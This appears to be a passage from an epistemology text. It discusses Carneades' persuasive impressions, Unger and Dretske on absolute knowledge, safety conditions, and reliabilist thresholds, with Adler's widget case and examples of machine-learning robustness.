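Carneades wrote nothing. His pupil Clitomachus reportedly recorded his teaching in 400 books, none of which survives, and admitted that he had never been able to find out what Carneades believed. According to Barnes's *Carneades (214–129 BC)* (1998), Carneades' immediate followers disagreed about how to reconcile the theory of persuasiveness with his scepticism. The difficulty arose partly because he had defended two different replies to the Stoics.

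In one reply, Carneades kept the Stoic ban on opinion but denied that action requires assent. Clitomachus took this to be Carneades' position and praised him for driving assent out of our minds. As Clitomachus explained it, the wise person can follow a persuasive impression, and can answer questions with "yes" or "no", without assenting in the full sense. In the other reply, Carneades agreed that action requires assent but allowed the wise person to assent to what is persuasive, provided she realises that she may be wrong. She then holds opinions, which no Stoic sage would do. Metrodorus of Stratonicea and Philo of Larissa took this second reply to be Carneades' position.

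Carneades may have held neither view. The Academics argued from their opponents' premises, so many scholars treat the whole theory as a move against the Stoics. On that reading, it would show that the Stoics had failed to rule out a life without kataleptic impressions. Obdrzalek replies that even as a debating move, the theory must answer the inaction objection. To do so, it must describe a way of living that is both possible and consistent with suspending judgment, and readers can judge whether it does without knowing what Carneades believed.

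### Cicero's "probabile"

Cicero translated *pithanon* as *probabile*, which English writers have often turned into "probable". The Latin word means something that invites approval. It doesn't imply a number, and the Greeks had no mathematical theory of probability from which Carneades could have taken one. His grades rank impressions, but they don't measure how much better a tested impression is than an untested one, and they provide no rule for combining two impressions into a single figure. Persuasive impressions can also conflict. A man may find it persuasive at the same moment that the thing on the floor is a snake and that it is a rope, although the probabilities of two incompatible claims cannot add up to more than 1. A persuasive claim can also be false, as in the Stoic example that whoever gives birth to something is its mother. A hen lays an egg but is not the egg's mother.

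Obdrzalek, who prefers the translation "probable", agrees that *pithanon* ordinarily meant "persuasive" and that the Greeks had no theory of probability. But she argues that they had the everyday idea that some things are likelier than others. They played dice, and Athenian lenders charged more interest on riskier voyages. Aristotle remarked that it is easy to repeat a throw of the dice once or twice but impossible ten thousand times. On her view, when Carneades called an impression persuasive, he drew on this everyday idea and meant that the evidence makes the impression more likely to be true than false.

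### The Stoic rejoinder

In Cicero's *Academica*, Lucullus says that nothing could be more frivolous than for the Academics to approve whatever strikes them at first glance. Carneades' checks answer that complaint. But the Academics admitted that an impression may pass every check and still be false, so the Stoics could ask what the checking had achieved.

A Stoic can ask how Carneades knew that persuasive impressions are mostly true. To find out, he would have to compare many of them with the facts, but without a mark of truth his only access to the facts is through more persuasive impressions. He can count how often later impressions have overturned earlier ones, but an error that the later impressions repeat will not show up in the count. Menelaus, for example, could look at the phantom again and again and see Helen every time. The makers of the image reader can measure its truth-ratio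 because they already have the right labels for their 1,000 test images, but nobody has a list of right answers for perception as a whole.

The Academic can reply that errors may be rare even without a mark that distinguishes true impressions from false ones. Every true impression could have a false double, but such doubles might hardly ever occur. The Stoic has shown only that nobody can be certain of the truth-ratio, and the Academic never claimed to be. Someone on Philo's side can add that the claim that persuasive impressions are mostly true is itself persuasive, and that nothing has so far overturned it. This reply is consistent, but it is circular and gives no independent support, because a person whose impressions were systematically false could say the same. Clitomachus can avoid the circularity by making no claim about the truth-ratio, but then he has to explain why anyone should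 bother with the checks.

Cicero also answered that the Stoic sage is in much the same position. A wise man boards a ship for a voyage of four miles, with a reliable crew, a good helmsman and fine weather. He does not know that he will arrive, because no impression he has now could guarantee it. He goes because it is persuasive that he will. The Stoics could reply, as Sphaerus did about the wax birds, that he assents only to its being reasonable to expect a safe arrival, but he still stakes his life on the arrival itself. A Stoic could still insist that the sage grasps the facts he reasons from, such as the state of the weather and the sea, whereas the Academic has to treat those too as impressions that have survived the checks so far.

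## Whether knowledge and justification come in degrees

Carneades graded impressions but not knowledge, and most philosophers today don't grade knowledge either. Hetherington (2005), in *Knowing (How It Is) That P*, describes the orthodox view that evidence for a belief can be better or worse but knowledge of a fact cannot. Philosophers call this view absolutism. Hetherington holds the opposing view, gradualism, on which knowledge comes in degrees.

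### Unger's argument from absolute terms

Peter Unger argued in a 1971 article and a book, *Ignorance* (1975), that people know hardly anything because the word "know" is so strict. His argument, as Stoutenburg reconstructs it in *Unger's Argument from Absolute Terms*, begins with words such as "flat". A flat surface has no bumps or curves at all, so nothing can be flatter. Unger called such words absolute terms and contrasted them with relative terms such as "bumpy".

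His test for telling them apart was whether "very" can be replaced with "very nearly" without much change of meaning. It can in "very flat", which suggests that people who call a surface very flat are describing how close it is to flat. It can't in "very bumpy", because a surface that is only nearly bumpy isn't bumpy. Flatness therefore has no degrees, although closeness to flatness does. Stoutenburg's desk has small nicks and a slight curve, so by this standard it is not flat, even though people would call it flat in conversation.

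Unger held that "certain" works like "flat". A person is certain of something only if she has no doubt about it whatever, so that nobody could be more confident of anything. The argument then runs:

1. Human beings are certain of hardly anything, if of anything at all.
2. Necessarily, a person knows something only if she is certain of it.
3. Human beings therefore know hardly anything, if anything at all.

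Unger treats certainty as a state of mind, so his argument would apply even to someone with excellent reasons for her belief, as long as she could be slightly more confident of something else. The Academics had instead attacked the quality of people's impressions.

Unger's main support for linking knowledge to certainty was that "He really knows that it is raining, but he isn't certain of it" sounds contradictory. Stoutenburg remarks that Unger gave very little argument beyond this. Students who hesitate over the date of the battle of Hastings seem to know it without being certain, but Unger replied that we speak loosely and charitably in such cases. Hauptli (2013), in *Lecture Supplement on Peter Unger’s “A Defense of Skepticism”*, points out, more damagingly, that "certain" can mean either that there is no plausible way of being wrong or that no doubt of any kind is possible. Knowledge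 may well require certainty in the first sense, but Unger's argument needs certainty to be rare, and it is rare enough only in the second sense.

In a separate paper, *An Argument for Skepticism*, Unger went further and concluded that nobody ever knows anything, not even the simplest truths of mathematics. He assumed that knowing something would entitle a person to be absolutely certain of it, and that absolute certainty is never a proper attitude. *Unger's argument for skepticism revisited* (2008) examines his case for each assumption and rejects both.

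Unger's position is an extreme form of infallibilism, the view that you can't know something if there is still a chance that you are wrong. Fallibilists think you can know it despite that chance. Larrauri Pertierra, in *Epistemic Closure Violation and Doxastic Modellability*, illustrates the disagreement with the sentence "I know that P, but I may be wrong", which fallibilists generally consider reasonable and infallibilists consider absurd.

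### Dretske's reply

Fred Dretske agreed with Unger that knowledge is absolute, but not that it is rare. In *The Pragmatic Dimension of Knowledge* (1981), he observes that one person can know a city, or Russian history, better than another. But if two people know that today is Friday, it makes no sense to say that one knows it better. More evidence may make a person more certain of what she already knew, but it does not make her know it better. Dretske compares this with heating water beyond its boiling point, which makes it hotter without making it boil any better.

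Dretske's reply to Unger, which Hauptli quotes at length, uses the word "empty" as an example. An empty warehouse has nothing in it, and nothing can be emptier than that. Yet a warehouse can be empty even if it contains light bulbs and air molecules, because they don't count as things when we ask about warehouses. What counts as a thing differs for a pocket or a football stadium. Dretske called such concepts relationally absolute, meaning that they are absolute relative to a standard. On his account, knowledge requires evidence that rules out every relevant alternative to what is known. To know that a bird is a heron at a lake where herons and egrets both feed, a birdwatcher has to rule out an egret but not a mechanical heron.

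Stoutenburg objects that a concept of this kind is not absolute. If a mirror is flatter than a road, then by Unger's test the road is only close to being flat, even if we ordinarily call it flat. Dretske could answer that comparing the road with a mirror changes the standard, because small bumps that nobody was considering before now count. On that answer, "The road is flat" was true when the driver said it. The reply saves ordinary knowledge, but only if there is a principled way to decide which alternatives are relevant.

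How people talk gives absolutism some support, though less than Dretske's examples suggest. Kavaz (2023), in *Degrees of Knowledge*, cites Gilbert Ryle's remark that a person can be part-trained but not part-informed. She replies that people do grade knowledge of facts, as in "You know very well that there was a fire". But that phrase usually means that the listener can't plead ignorance, and it doesn't obviously express a degree of knowledge. Her better example is someone who says he knows that public transport in Vienna runs until 23:30, but admits that he doesn't "really" know when a friend badly needs a bus at 23:15. A gradualist can say that he had a low grade of knowledge all along, while an absolutist can say that he never knew or, following Dretske, that the friend's need made more alternatives relevant.

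### Knowledge as safe belief

The safety condition is one way to decide which possible errors matter. It requires that a person's belief could not easily have been false. Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, credits the condition to Ernest Sosa, Timothy Williamson and Duncan Pritchard. Philosophers make "easily" more exact by using possible worlds, which are ways things might have been. A world is nearby if it is relevantly similar to the actual one, and a belief is safe if it is true in every nearby world in which the person holds it.

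Suppose someone glances at a stopped clock that shows 8:14, and it happens to be 8:14. Her belief about the time is true, and clocks are normally good evidence. But if she had looked a minute later, she would still have believed it was 8:14 and been wrong. Her belief is not safe, so she does not know the time.

If safety is necessary for knowledge, knowledge can be all-or-nothing even though no source is perfect. A belief is unsafe if it is false in even one nearby world, and fully safe otherwise. The source of a safe belief may still go wrong in more distant worlds, and even in the actual world on quite different cases. Jones can know that there is a goat 30 yards in front of him even if his eyes often mislead him about animals on a far ridge. For knowledge, the Stoics would have required an impression that could never be false.

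If knowledge requires safety, a person with an excellent source can also lack knowledge. In Goldman's example, a man drives through an area full of papier-mâché barn fronts that look exactly like barns from the road. By chance he looks at one of the few real barns and believes it is a barn. His eyesight is as reliable as ever, but he could easily have looked at a fake, so his belief is unsafe. Unlike a reliability threshold, which applies to the source as a whole, safety applies to one belief in one set of surroundings.

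### Robustness in learned systems

Vandenburgh uses safety to argue that high accuracy is not enough for trust in a learned system. He defines trusting a system as accepting its answers without further inquiry, and he holds that we should do this only if we are in a position to know that they are correct. The system must therefore be accurate and also robust, meaning roughly that its answers stay correct when circumstances change slightly.

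His main example, taken from work by DeGrave and colleagues, is a system that detects Covid-19 from chest X-rays. The images of patients with Covid came from one collection and those of patients without it from another. The system learned to use differences between the two collections, such as the amount of space above the patient's shoulders, and it did very well in tests. DeGrave and colleagues then made images that combined healthy lungs with the background features of Covid patients, and the system did worse on them. Even if such a system were usually right in a hospital, some of its correct diagnoses would depend on how the patient happened to be standing.

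Accuracy can also come almost entirely from background statistics. If 2% of patients have a disease, a system that always answers "no disease" is correct for 98% of them but detects no cases. Vandenburgh compares such answers with the Blue Bus case, a standard example in the philosophy of law. A bus has caused a crash, and the only evidence against the Blue Bus company is that it runs 80% of the buses in the city. The company is probably responsible, but most people think a court should not hold it liable on that evidence alone. A reliabilist might say that 80% is too low, but that explanation fails for anyone who thinks the court should still refuse if the company ran 99% of the buses.

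Some of the image reader's correct labels may give a user knowledge while others do not. Suppose it labels any tall wading bird among reeds "heron". Nearly all such birds in its test set were herons, so this shortcut caused few of its 27 mistakes on common images. A user photographs a heron among reeds at a lake where egrets are just as common. The label "heron" is correct, and the system's truth-ratio on common images is 97%. But the system would have given an egret there the same label, so the user does not know that the bird is a heron. On a lawn without reeds, the system has to use the bird's colour and bill, and it would have labelled an egret correctly. A user who accepts the label "heron" there may well know what she is looking at. A process reliabilist who measures reliability over all common images has to give both beliefs the same standing.

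Fragility can take another form. Suppose that a slight turn of the camera would have changed the label for the same heron from "heron" to "stork". The user would then have falsely believed that the bird was a stork. Her actual belief that it is a heron can still be safe on the definition above, because she would not have held that belief falsely. Robustness, as engineers usually understand it, is stricter because it requires the answer to stay correct under small changes of input. Safety would be equally strict only if it required that the same method could not easily have produced any false belief.

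In another respect, safety is a weaker requirement than engineers sometimes impose, because a system can meet it without ignoring irrelevant features altogether. Vandenburgh imagines a system that has to report whether *x* is 0 or 1, and that also receives an irrelevant number *y*, also 0 or 1. It calculates *z* = *x* + 0.3*xy* and answers "1" if *z* is greater than 0.5. If *x* is 0, *z* is 0, and if *x* is 1, *z* is 1 or 1.3. Although *y* can change *z*, it never changes the answer, so the answers are safe.

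Whether an answer is safe also depends on where people use the system. Vandenburgh describes a Covid detector that mistakes SARS for Covid. Where SARS is very rare, the detector can be accurate and its diagnoses safe. In a hospital with many SARS patients, even its correct diagnoses of Covid are unsafe, because the patient could easily have been someone with SARS. He treats deliberate attacks in the same way. Researchers have changed an image classifier's answer by altering a single pixel, but a mule painted to look like a zebra can fool people too, and we don't conclude that nobody at a zoo knows what a zebra is. Safety depends on how likely an attack is where the system is in use. It is therefore harder to achieve for a system that reads posts from the general public than for one that only reads a hospital's own scans.

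Durán and other reliabilists about algorithms need not accept this. They can agree that relying on shoulder space is a bad sign, but only because it tends to lower accuracy in new hospitals. They disagree with Vandenburgh about whether a user needs knowledge or only justification. Vandenburgh's argument is most convincing when someone will act on a single answer without checking it, and weaker for tasks like sorting email, where people care about the total number of mistakes.

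### Better and worse knowledge of one fact

Hetherington thinks that philosophers have mostly assumed absolutism without arguing for it. His own example is his knowledge that he has two hands. A surgeon knows the same thing about herself, but she also knows how the tendons and veins in her hands are arranged and how they work. Hetherington says that she knows more fully how it is that she has hands, meaning that she knows more of what having them consists in. He then argues as follows:

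1. Anyone who knows that she has hands knows, at least to some extent, how it is that she has them.
2. Anyone who knows to some extent how it is that she has hands knows that she has them.
3. Knowing that she has hands therefore amounts to knowing, to some extent, how it is that she has them.
4. Since a person can know more or less fully how it is that she has hands, her knowledge that she has hands also comes in degrees.

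The first two steps show at most that nobody has one kind of knowledge without the other, which is not enough for the conclusion. People are parents exactly when they have some number of children, but a mother of five is not more of a parent than a mother of one. Hetherington needs the two kinds of knowledge to be the same, and an absolutist will deny that they are. The absolutist will say that the surgeon knows many more facts about hands than Hetherington does, but that both know equally well that they have hands.

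In *Knowledge Comes in Degrees*, Pallagrosi distinguishes two ways knowledge could be gradable. It is extrinsically gradable if one person can know more facts than another, which absolutists accept, and intrinsically gradable if a person can know a single fact better or worse, which they deny. Pallagrosi defends intrinsic gradability using the traditional analysis, in which justification is a necessary part of knowledge. A person can be better justified by having more evidence or a stronger kind of evidence. Because justification comes in degrees, he concludes that knowledge does too, at least derivatively. Hetherington's 2001 book, *Good Knowledge, Bad Knowledge*, likewise ranked knowledge by the strength of its justification.

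Changsheng Lai is a gradualist, but he argues that this conclusion does not follow, because a whole can have graded parts without being graded itself. In many countries a person must be at least 18 to vote, so eligibility depends partly on age, but a 60-year-old is not more eligible than a 20-year-old. Pallagrosi may avoid this objection by using the word "derivatively", but doing so weakens his claim. If "better knowledge" only means knowledge with better justification, Dretske could accept the claim, since he allows that evidence can keep improving after a person knows something.

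Lai thinks the debate has focused on the wrong kind of degree. As Kavaz explains Lai's view, Hetherington and his opponents all treat knowledge as a threshold concept, with a definite point at which a belief becomes knowledge, and disagree only about whether there are grades above that point. Medical obesity is a threshold concept, because someone just below the cut-off is not obese. Red is a spectrum concept, because some examples of red are clearer than others but there is no point on the spectrum at which red begins. Lai holds that knowledge is like red, so gradualists should give up the threshold too.

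This view is more radical, and it could explain why people hesitate over so many cases. But the lack of a sharp boundary does not by itself show that knowledge comes in degrees. An absolutist can accept that there are unclear cases between knowing and not knowing, as there are between few and many in the sorites, and still hold that everyone who clearly knows a fact knows it equally well. Lai also needs to claim that some clear cases of knowledge are more fully knowledge than others.

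Baron Reed's version of gradualism, as Larrauri Pertierra reports it, avoids some of these difficulties by treating "knowledge" as a term that covers many grades, with certainty at the top. Saying that someone knows is enough for most purposes. When a lot depends on the answer, we switch to more exact descriptions, such as "pretty sure". On this view, the man in Vienna was right both to say that he knew and to say something more exact when his friend needed the bus.

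### The paradox of graded justification

Most philosophers have treated justification differently and taken its degrees for granted. Goldman argued for his theory partly on the ground that it explains why some beliefs are more justified than others. Logins, in *The Paradox of Graded Justification*, argues that this assumption conflicts with two others that are just as attractive:

- Justification is an absolute property, like being empty or straight.
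- Justification comes in degrees.
- Absolute properties do not come in degrees.

These three claims cannot all be true. In favour of the claim that justification is absolute, Logins points out that many philosophers define a justified belief as one that a person is permitted to hold, or one that complies with a norm. Permission does not seem to have degrees. A driver finds out whether she may park by reading the sign, without comparing her parking with anyone else's, and it would be odd to say that someone else's parking was more permitted than hers. Tallness does depend on a comparison, since a child can be tall for her age without being tall for a basketball player.

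The evidence that justification comes in degrees is mostly linguistic. Hawthorne and Logins find in *Graded epistemic justification* (2020) that "justified" passes the usual tests for a gradable adjective. People say that one thing is as justified as another, ask how justified a fear is, and call a decision completely justified. But "justified" differs from "tall", which can't be modified by "completely", and "She was justified but could have been more justified" sounds slightly odd. People also rarely attach numbers to justification. Their web search found 61,300 uses of "twice as confident" and 6 of "twice as justified". They also note that someone who believes that a fair coin will land heads is not justified at all, although the probability of heads is one half. Both findings count against equating degrees of justification with degrees of probability.

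The claim that absolute properties have no degrees depends on a theory about comparison. According to the linguist Heather Burnett, "John is taller than Mary" is true if, in some group of people, John counts as tall and Mary does not. Whether a room is empty does not vary with the group of rooms under consideration, so rooms cannot literally be compared for emptiness in this way.

Each way out of the paradox has a price:

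| Claim given up | Resulting view | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Justification is absolute | "Justified" works like "tall", with a standard that varies with the context | It is hard to see how justification could still amount to permission or compliance |
| Absolute properties have no degrees | "Justified" is absolute but has a scale with a fixed end | It conflicts with Burnett's theory of comparison |
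| Justification comes in degrees | "More justified" is loose talk | It has to explain why such talk seems so natural |

Logins considers whether someone could deny that justification is absolute and still treat it as normative, by defining it in terms of good consequences, intellectual virtue or reasons. He finds an absolute notion in each case. Reasons, for example, can have more or less weight, but a belief either has sufficient reasons or does not.

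Giving degrees to absolute properties is less clearly a problem. "Wet" is an absolute term, because a shirt with any water on it is wet whatever other shirts are like, yet one shirt can literally be wetter than another. Logins admits that this is a serious problem for Burnett's theory, but replies that "justified" also has uses that are more like "empty" than "wet", and that the paradox returns for those uses.

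Logins's own solution is to deny that justification comes in degrees. "France is more hexagonal than Poland" is easy to understand, although a shape is either a hexagon or not. In the same way, he suggests, people who call one belief more justified than another are speaking loosely about how close each comes to being justified. They may have in mind each belief's probability, the reliability of its source, or something else. He thinks this explains why philosophers have proposed so many scales of justification.

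Logins's account works well for beliefs that fall short of being justified, but less well for his main example. He wants to explain why the belief that the Earth is round seems more justified than the belief that an impact from space killed the dinosaurs. If both beliefs are justified, neither is closer to being justified than the other. If only the belief about the Earth is strictly justified, "justified" begins to look like "flat" in Unger's argument, and hardly any belief will qualify. Logins could say that the comparison is really about probability, but then closeness to justification no longer explains it.

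### An all-or-nothing status with a graded basis

A middle position is that support for a belief comes in degrees, but being justified is all-or-nothing. A belief is justified if it has enough support, just as a student passes an exam with a high enough mark. In a version Logins discusses, "justification" names the scale and "justified" means having reached a certain point on it. He objects that the noun and the adjective seem to refer to the same property, as "redness" and "red" do, and that it would be surprising if so many philosophers had confused two properties.

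That objection is to a claim about words, and the middle position doesn't need that claim. Its defender can use "support" or "reliability" for the scale and keep "justification" for the status. Logins accepts that probability, reliability and closeness to being justified all come in degrees, so he already accepts most of what the position needs. He rules out calling one justified belief literally more justified than another.

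Knowledge can also be all-or-nothing while depending on something that comes in degrees. In Dretske's example, temperature varies continuously, but water either boils or does not. Similarly, for safety, worlds can be more or less similar to the actual one, but a belief either is or is not true in all the worlds that are similar enough. Vandenburgh suggests counting a possibility as nearby if its probability is above some level. On this view, if the share of SARS patients in a hospital slowly rises, the detector's correct Covid diagnoses will at some point stop being knowledge, even though the detector has not changed.

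Anyone who holds the middle position has to explain why the threshold falls where it does. Larrauri Pertierra raises this as an objection to fallibilism in general, arguing that any standard short of certainty is arbitrary because it depends on people's interests and not on the fact in question. Michael Hannon, whose view he discusses, derives the standard from what a community needs from its informants. It should be high enough that anyone who meets it is reliable enough for most practical decisions, and low enough that knowledge is still widely available. A standard with that purpose is not arbitrary, even though it depends on human needs. But it does not give an exact figure, and someone making an unusually risky decision may need more than knowledge in Hannon's sense before acting.

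## Justified belief as a high enough share of truths

Most writers state process reliabilism as an all-or-nothing account of justification, though it rests on reliability, which comes in degrees. A belief is justified if and only if the process that produced it has a truth-ratio higher than a reliability threshold, *r*.

Goldman limits *r* to values below 1 and well above one half. If only error-free processes passed, every justified belief would be true, and the theory would collapse justification into truth, as Comesaña points out in *What Lottery Problem for Reliabilism?* If *r* were one half, a process for answering yes-or-no questions could pass while doing no better than tossing a coin.

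The definition also has to specify which uses of a process count. Comesaña rejects counting only actual uses, because a process that people have used only a few times may have been right or wrong each time by luck. Including possible uses close to the actual ones helps, but someone then has to decide which are close. He therefore considers defining reliability in terms of probability. If *e* is the evidence on which a person bases her belief that *p*, the process is reliable if and only if Pr(*p* | *e*) > *r*, where *r* is the threshold. This probability is a fact about the world and does not depend on how confident she is.

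A different threshold view concerns confidence. On the Lockean view, named after John Locke, believing something is having a credence in it above some level, such as 0.9. This defines belief but leaves open whether the belief is justified. A gambler whose wishful thinking gives him a credence of 0.95 that his horse will win believes that it will, but a reliabilist denies that he is justified. A nervous birdwatcher with excellent eyes may have a credence of only 0.7 that the bird in front of her is a heron. By the Lockean standard she doesn't yet believe it, so the reliabilist has no belief to assess.

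### A boundary at 90%

Suppose that *r* is 90%, and compare three sources with truth-ratios of 89.9%, 90.1% and 99.9%. Over 1,000 answers they make 101, 99 and 1 mistakes. On the threshold view, beliefs from the first source are unjustified and beliefs from the other two are equally justified, even though the first two sources differ by only two mistakes and the last two differ by 98.

A defender can reply that *r* is vague, so there is no sharp line between 89.9% and 90.1%, and both sources are borderline. This answers the first comparison but not the second, between sources at 96% and 99.9%. Both may be well above the borderline range, and they still get the same verdict even though the first makes forty times as many mistakes.

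A more promising reply is that the verdict was never meant to record everything about a source. Someone choosing between two sources can compare their truth-ratios directly, as a hospital choosing between two qualified doctors can ask for their examination marks. But anyone who gives this reply admits that the status of being justified is little help in making such a choice.

### What could fix the number

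The image reader's overall truth-ratio of 92.3% is high enough if *r* is 90% but not if *r* is 95%, and nothing in the idea of justification seems to make one figure right and the other wrong. Laurence BonJour raised this objection against accounts of knowledge that tolerate some risk of error, and later writers call it the threshold problem.

Beddor (2026), in *Reliabilism and its Rivals*, presents Goldman's answer, which is that an analysis should be only as precise as the concept it analyses. Nobody expects an account of "expensive" to give an exact price at which things become expensive, and "justified" is vague too. This explains why there is no exact figure, but a critic can still ask why the vague region lies around 90% rather than 70%. The prices of similar goods set the standard for "expensive". If "justified" works the same way, its standard should also shift with the comparison,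 and then there is no single *r*. "Tall" and "expensive" also describe things that come in degrees, so the analogy suits a graded account at least as well.

Another answer sets the required level of reliability by what people use the standard for. Hannon proposes that the level for knowledge should suit a community's need for good informants, and this could be adapted to justification. Olsson (2016), in *A Naturalistic Approach to the Generality Problem*, suggests that people may use more than one level. In his hypothetical example, they associate seeing with being reliable enough for most practical purposes, and seeing clearly with being very reliable, enough for science or the law. A belief could then be justified for one purpose and unjustified for another, which the original definition did not allow.

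### The lottery argument

A lottery sells 1,000 tickets and draws one winner. Before hearing the result, a ticket holder concludes from the odds alone that her ticket lost. If every holder reasoned this way, 999 of the 1,000 would be right, a higher share of truths than many ordinary sources of knowledge provide. Yet most philosophers deny that she knows her ticket lost, though they accept that she could learn this from a newspaper, even one that misprints more than one result in 1,000.

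Comesaña replies that this is no objection to reliabilism about justification. Many philosophers accept that the ticket holder is justified in believing that she lost, so the case shows at most that knowledge requires more than justified true belief, even when the belief escapes Gettier's problem. A defender of the safety condition can say that she doesn't know she lost because her ticket could easily have won, and she would still have believed that it lost.

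In *Reliabilist Justification (or Knowledge) as a Good Truth-Ratio*, Adler (2005) devised a case that is harder to set aside, because two people use different methods on the same question. A factory makes widgets, and exactly one in every 1,000 is defective. Smith, who knows this, plays a video game and stamps every widget "OK" without looking at it. Jones carefully tests each widget with a detector, and each test has a 0.003 chance of error. Smith is right 999 times in 1,000, and Jones about 997 times. Smith offers his manager an even-odds bet on every widget he and Jones disagree about.

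Adler argues that only Jones can know that a widget is sound, even though Smith has the better record. If the widget had been defective, Smith would still have believed it was sound, and Jones would not. Adler also argues that only Jones is justified in accepting outright that it is sound. Smith is entitled to a credence of 0.999, but if he said flatly that a particular widget was sound, his manager would tell him that he was only almost sure. If Adler is right, a high truth-ratio is not what makes a belief justified.

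Comesaña's reply depends on separating the two verdicts that Jones can reach. If the detector is wrong about 0.3% of sound widgets and 0.3% of defective ones, a million widgets would on average give these results:

| | Detector reads "OK" | Detector reads "Defect" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound widgets | 996,003 | 2,997 | 999,000 |
| Defective widgets | 3 | 997 | 1,000 |
| All | 996,006 | 3,994 | 1,000,000 |

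When Jones believes on the basis of the detector that a widget is sound, she is wrong only 3 times in 996,006, so the probability that she is right is about 0.999997, compared with 0.999 for Smith. Her belief is therefore both more reliable and more justified than his. When the detector reads "Defect", though, only about a quarter of the widgets are defective. Jones should not believe those readings, and Smith would win about three in four of his bets on those widgets. His record is better than hers only if we count her two kinds of verdict together, so the objection depends partly on how we classify processes.

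Comesaña also considers taking 0.997 as the probability that a widget is sound when the detector reads "OK". Since 99.9% of all widgets are sound, the detector would have to be very bad. For example, it might pass 35% of sound widgets and 99.9% of defective ones. Once people understand this, he argues, they no longer think Jones is better justified than Smith.

Adler had anticipated part of this reply. He imagines a third worker, Brown, who uses the detector and also takes the rate of defects into account, and calculates the same figure of 0.999997 for him. But Adler denies that this helps the reliabilist. If Brown still assigns his verdict a small probability of error, he is in Smith's position with a smaller chance of being wrong, and if he accepts it outright, he is in Jones's. Adler thinks that critics confuse a method's fixed probability of failure with ordinary fallibility. Smith's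 method guarantees one mistake in every batch of 1,000, whereas Jones could get every widget right, and her occasional mistakes come from disturbances outside her method.

But the guarantee can't be what matters, because it comes only from the stipulation that exactly one widget in each 1,000 is defective. If each widget instead had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being defective, about 37% of batches would contain no defects. Smith would be right about every widget in those batches, yet he still wouldn't seem to know that any particular one was sound. The more obvious fault in his method is that, like the system that always answers "no disease", it takes no account of the particular case being judged.

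For readers who agree with Adler that Smith is not justified, Comesaña offers two other definitions of reliability. One requires the evidence to raise the probability of the belief by more than *r*, so that Pr(*p* | *e*) − Pr(*p*) > *r*. Smith's evidence leaves the probability at 0.999, and Jones's raises it by 0.000997. Her increase is tiny because the probability was already so high, so Comesaña suggests letting *r* shrink as Pr(*p* | *e*) grows. This definition needs a probability for *p* before the evidence, and often there isn't one. For instance, Comesaña thinks the question of how probable it is, given nothing at all, that there are flowers in his yard has no answer.

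For such cases he uses the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the belief is true divided by its probability if the belief is false. This ratio must exceed 1 + *r*. Smith's ratio is 1, because he has the same evidence whether or not the widget is sound, so he fails whatever the value of *r*. The ratio for Jones's "OK" verdicts is 0.997 divided by 0.003, or about 332.

But a high likelihood ratio is not enough for justification. The ratio for Jones's "Defect" verdicts is also 332, and three in four of those verdicts are false. Comesaña avoids counting these verdicts as justified in the factory case by using the likelihood ratio only where *p* has no prior probability. It would be simpler to require both that the belief is probably true and that the evidence favours it. Jones's "OK" verdicts meet both requirements, Smith's "OK" verdicts fail the second, and Jones's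 "Defect" verdicts fail the first. The truth-ratio would then be only part of what justifies a belief.

### Ten answers at once

Suppose a user of the image reader accepts its labels for ten common images, each with a 97% chance of being right. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten are right is 0.97^10, or about 74%. With the threshold *r* at 90%, she is justified in believing each label, but not in believing that all ten are right. She would be justified in believing that three labels are all right, at about 91%, but not four, at about 89%.

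The 74% figure assumes that the reader's mistakes are independent. If the reader always got either all ten labels right or all ten wrong, the chance that all were right would be 97%. If it never made more than one mistake in a set of ten, the chance would be 70%.

People ordinarily assume that someone who is justified in believing each of several things is also justified in believing all of them together. Goldman's theory seems to imply this too. A conjunction (a claim that several things are all true) can't be false if its parts are true, so the step from the ten labels to their conjunction is perfectly conditionally reliable. By his clause for reasoning, the combined belief is therefore justified if the separate beliefs are. The same holds for 100 labels, so the clause can count the belief that all 100 are right as justified even though the chance of that is only about 5%.

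The Lockean view has a similar problem, which Comesaña illustrates with a large lottery. Someone has a very high credence, of each ticket, that it will lose, so on the Lockean view she believes of each ticket that it will lose. If anyone who believes two things also believes their conjunction, then she believes that every ticket will lose, even though she knows that one will win. Comesaña adds that the same argument applies to rational belief. He doesn't count it against reliabilism in particular, because every theory linking belief to degrees of confidence faces it. But the problem also follows from Goldman's clause for reasoning, which doesn't involve credences, so a reliabilist who rejects the Lockean view still needs an answer.

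Raising the standard for individual answers only lets more of them be combined before the same problem appears. If each answer is independently right 99.9% of the time, the chance that all of them are right is still above a 90% threshold for 105 answers, but below it for 106. Only perfect sources avoid the problem entirely, and requiring them is close to the Stoic position.

The reliabilist can instead give up the assumption about conjunctions and require the whole process from the first inputs to the conclusion to be reliable. This fits how people treat long documents, since the editor of an encyclopedia may stand by each entry while expecting that at least one is wrong. The drawback is that valid reasoning from justified beliefs no longer guarantees a justified conclusion. Someone who reasons from many premises has to keep track of how much risk of error has built up, even if every step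 is flawless.

### Justification that rises with reliability

All these arguments assume that a belief is either justified or not. Comesaña thinks it is in the spirit of reliabilism to add that the more reliable the process, the more justified the belief. A philosopher could also drop the threshold, so that justification is only a matter of degree. Sources that are 89.9% and 90.1% reliable would then confer almost the same justification, and a source that is 99.9% reliable would confer more. Nobody would have to find the right value for *r*. A belief that ten labels are all correct would be less justified than a belief that one of them is correct.

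The lottery argument is harder to answer, however, if justification rises with the truth-ratio, because a belief based on the odds in a large enough lottery is then more justified than almost anything people learn by looking. A threshold theorist can at least say that Smith and Jones both pass the threshold. Comesaña accepts this consequence for those who think Smith may be justified, but anyone who agrees with Adler will want the scale to measure something besides the truth-ratio.

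The graded version is also incomplete without a description of its scale. According to Hawthorne and Logins, a person who believes a fair coin will land heads is not justified at all. If they are right, justification has to start from zero somewhere above one half, at least for yes-or-no questions, so the graded version still has a small threshold at the bottom of its scale. It is also unclear how fast justification should rise with reliability. Going from 90% to 99% adds nine percentage points and removes nine-tenths of the mistakes. Going from 99% to 99.9% removes nine-tenths of the remaining mistakes but adds only 0.9 points. The principle "more reliable, more justified" ranks the three sources but doesn't determine which of these increases should add more justification.

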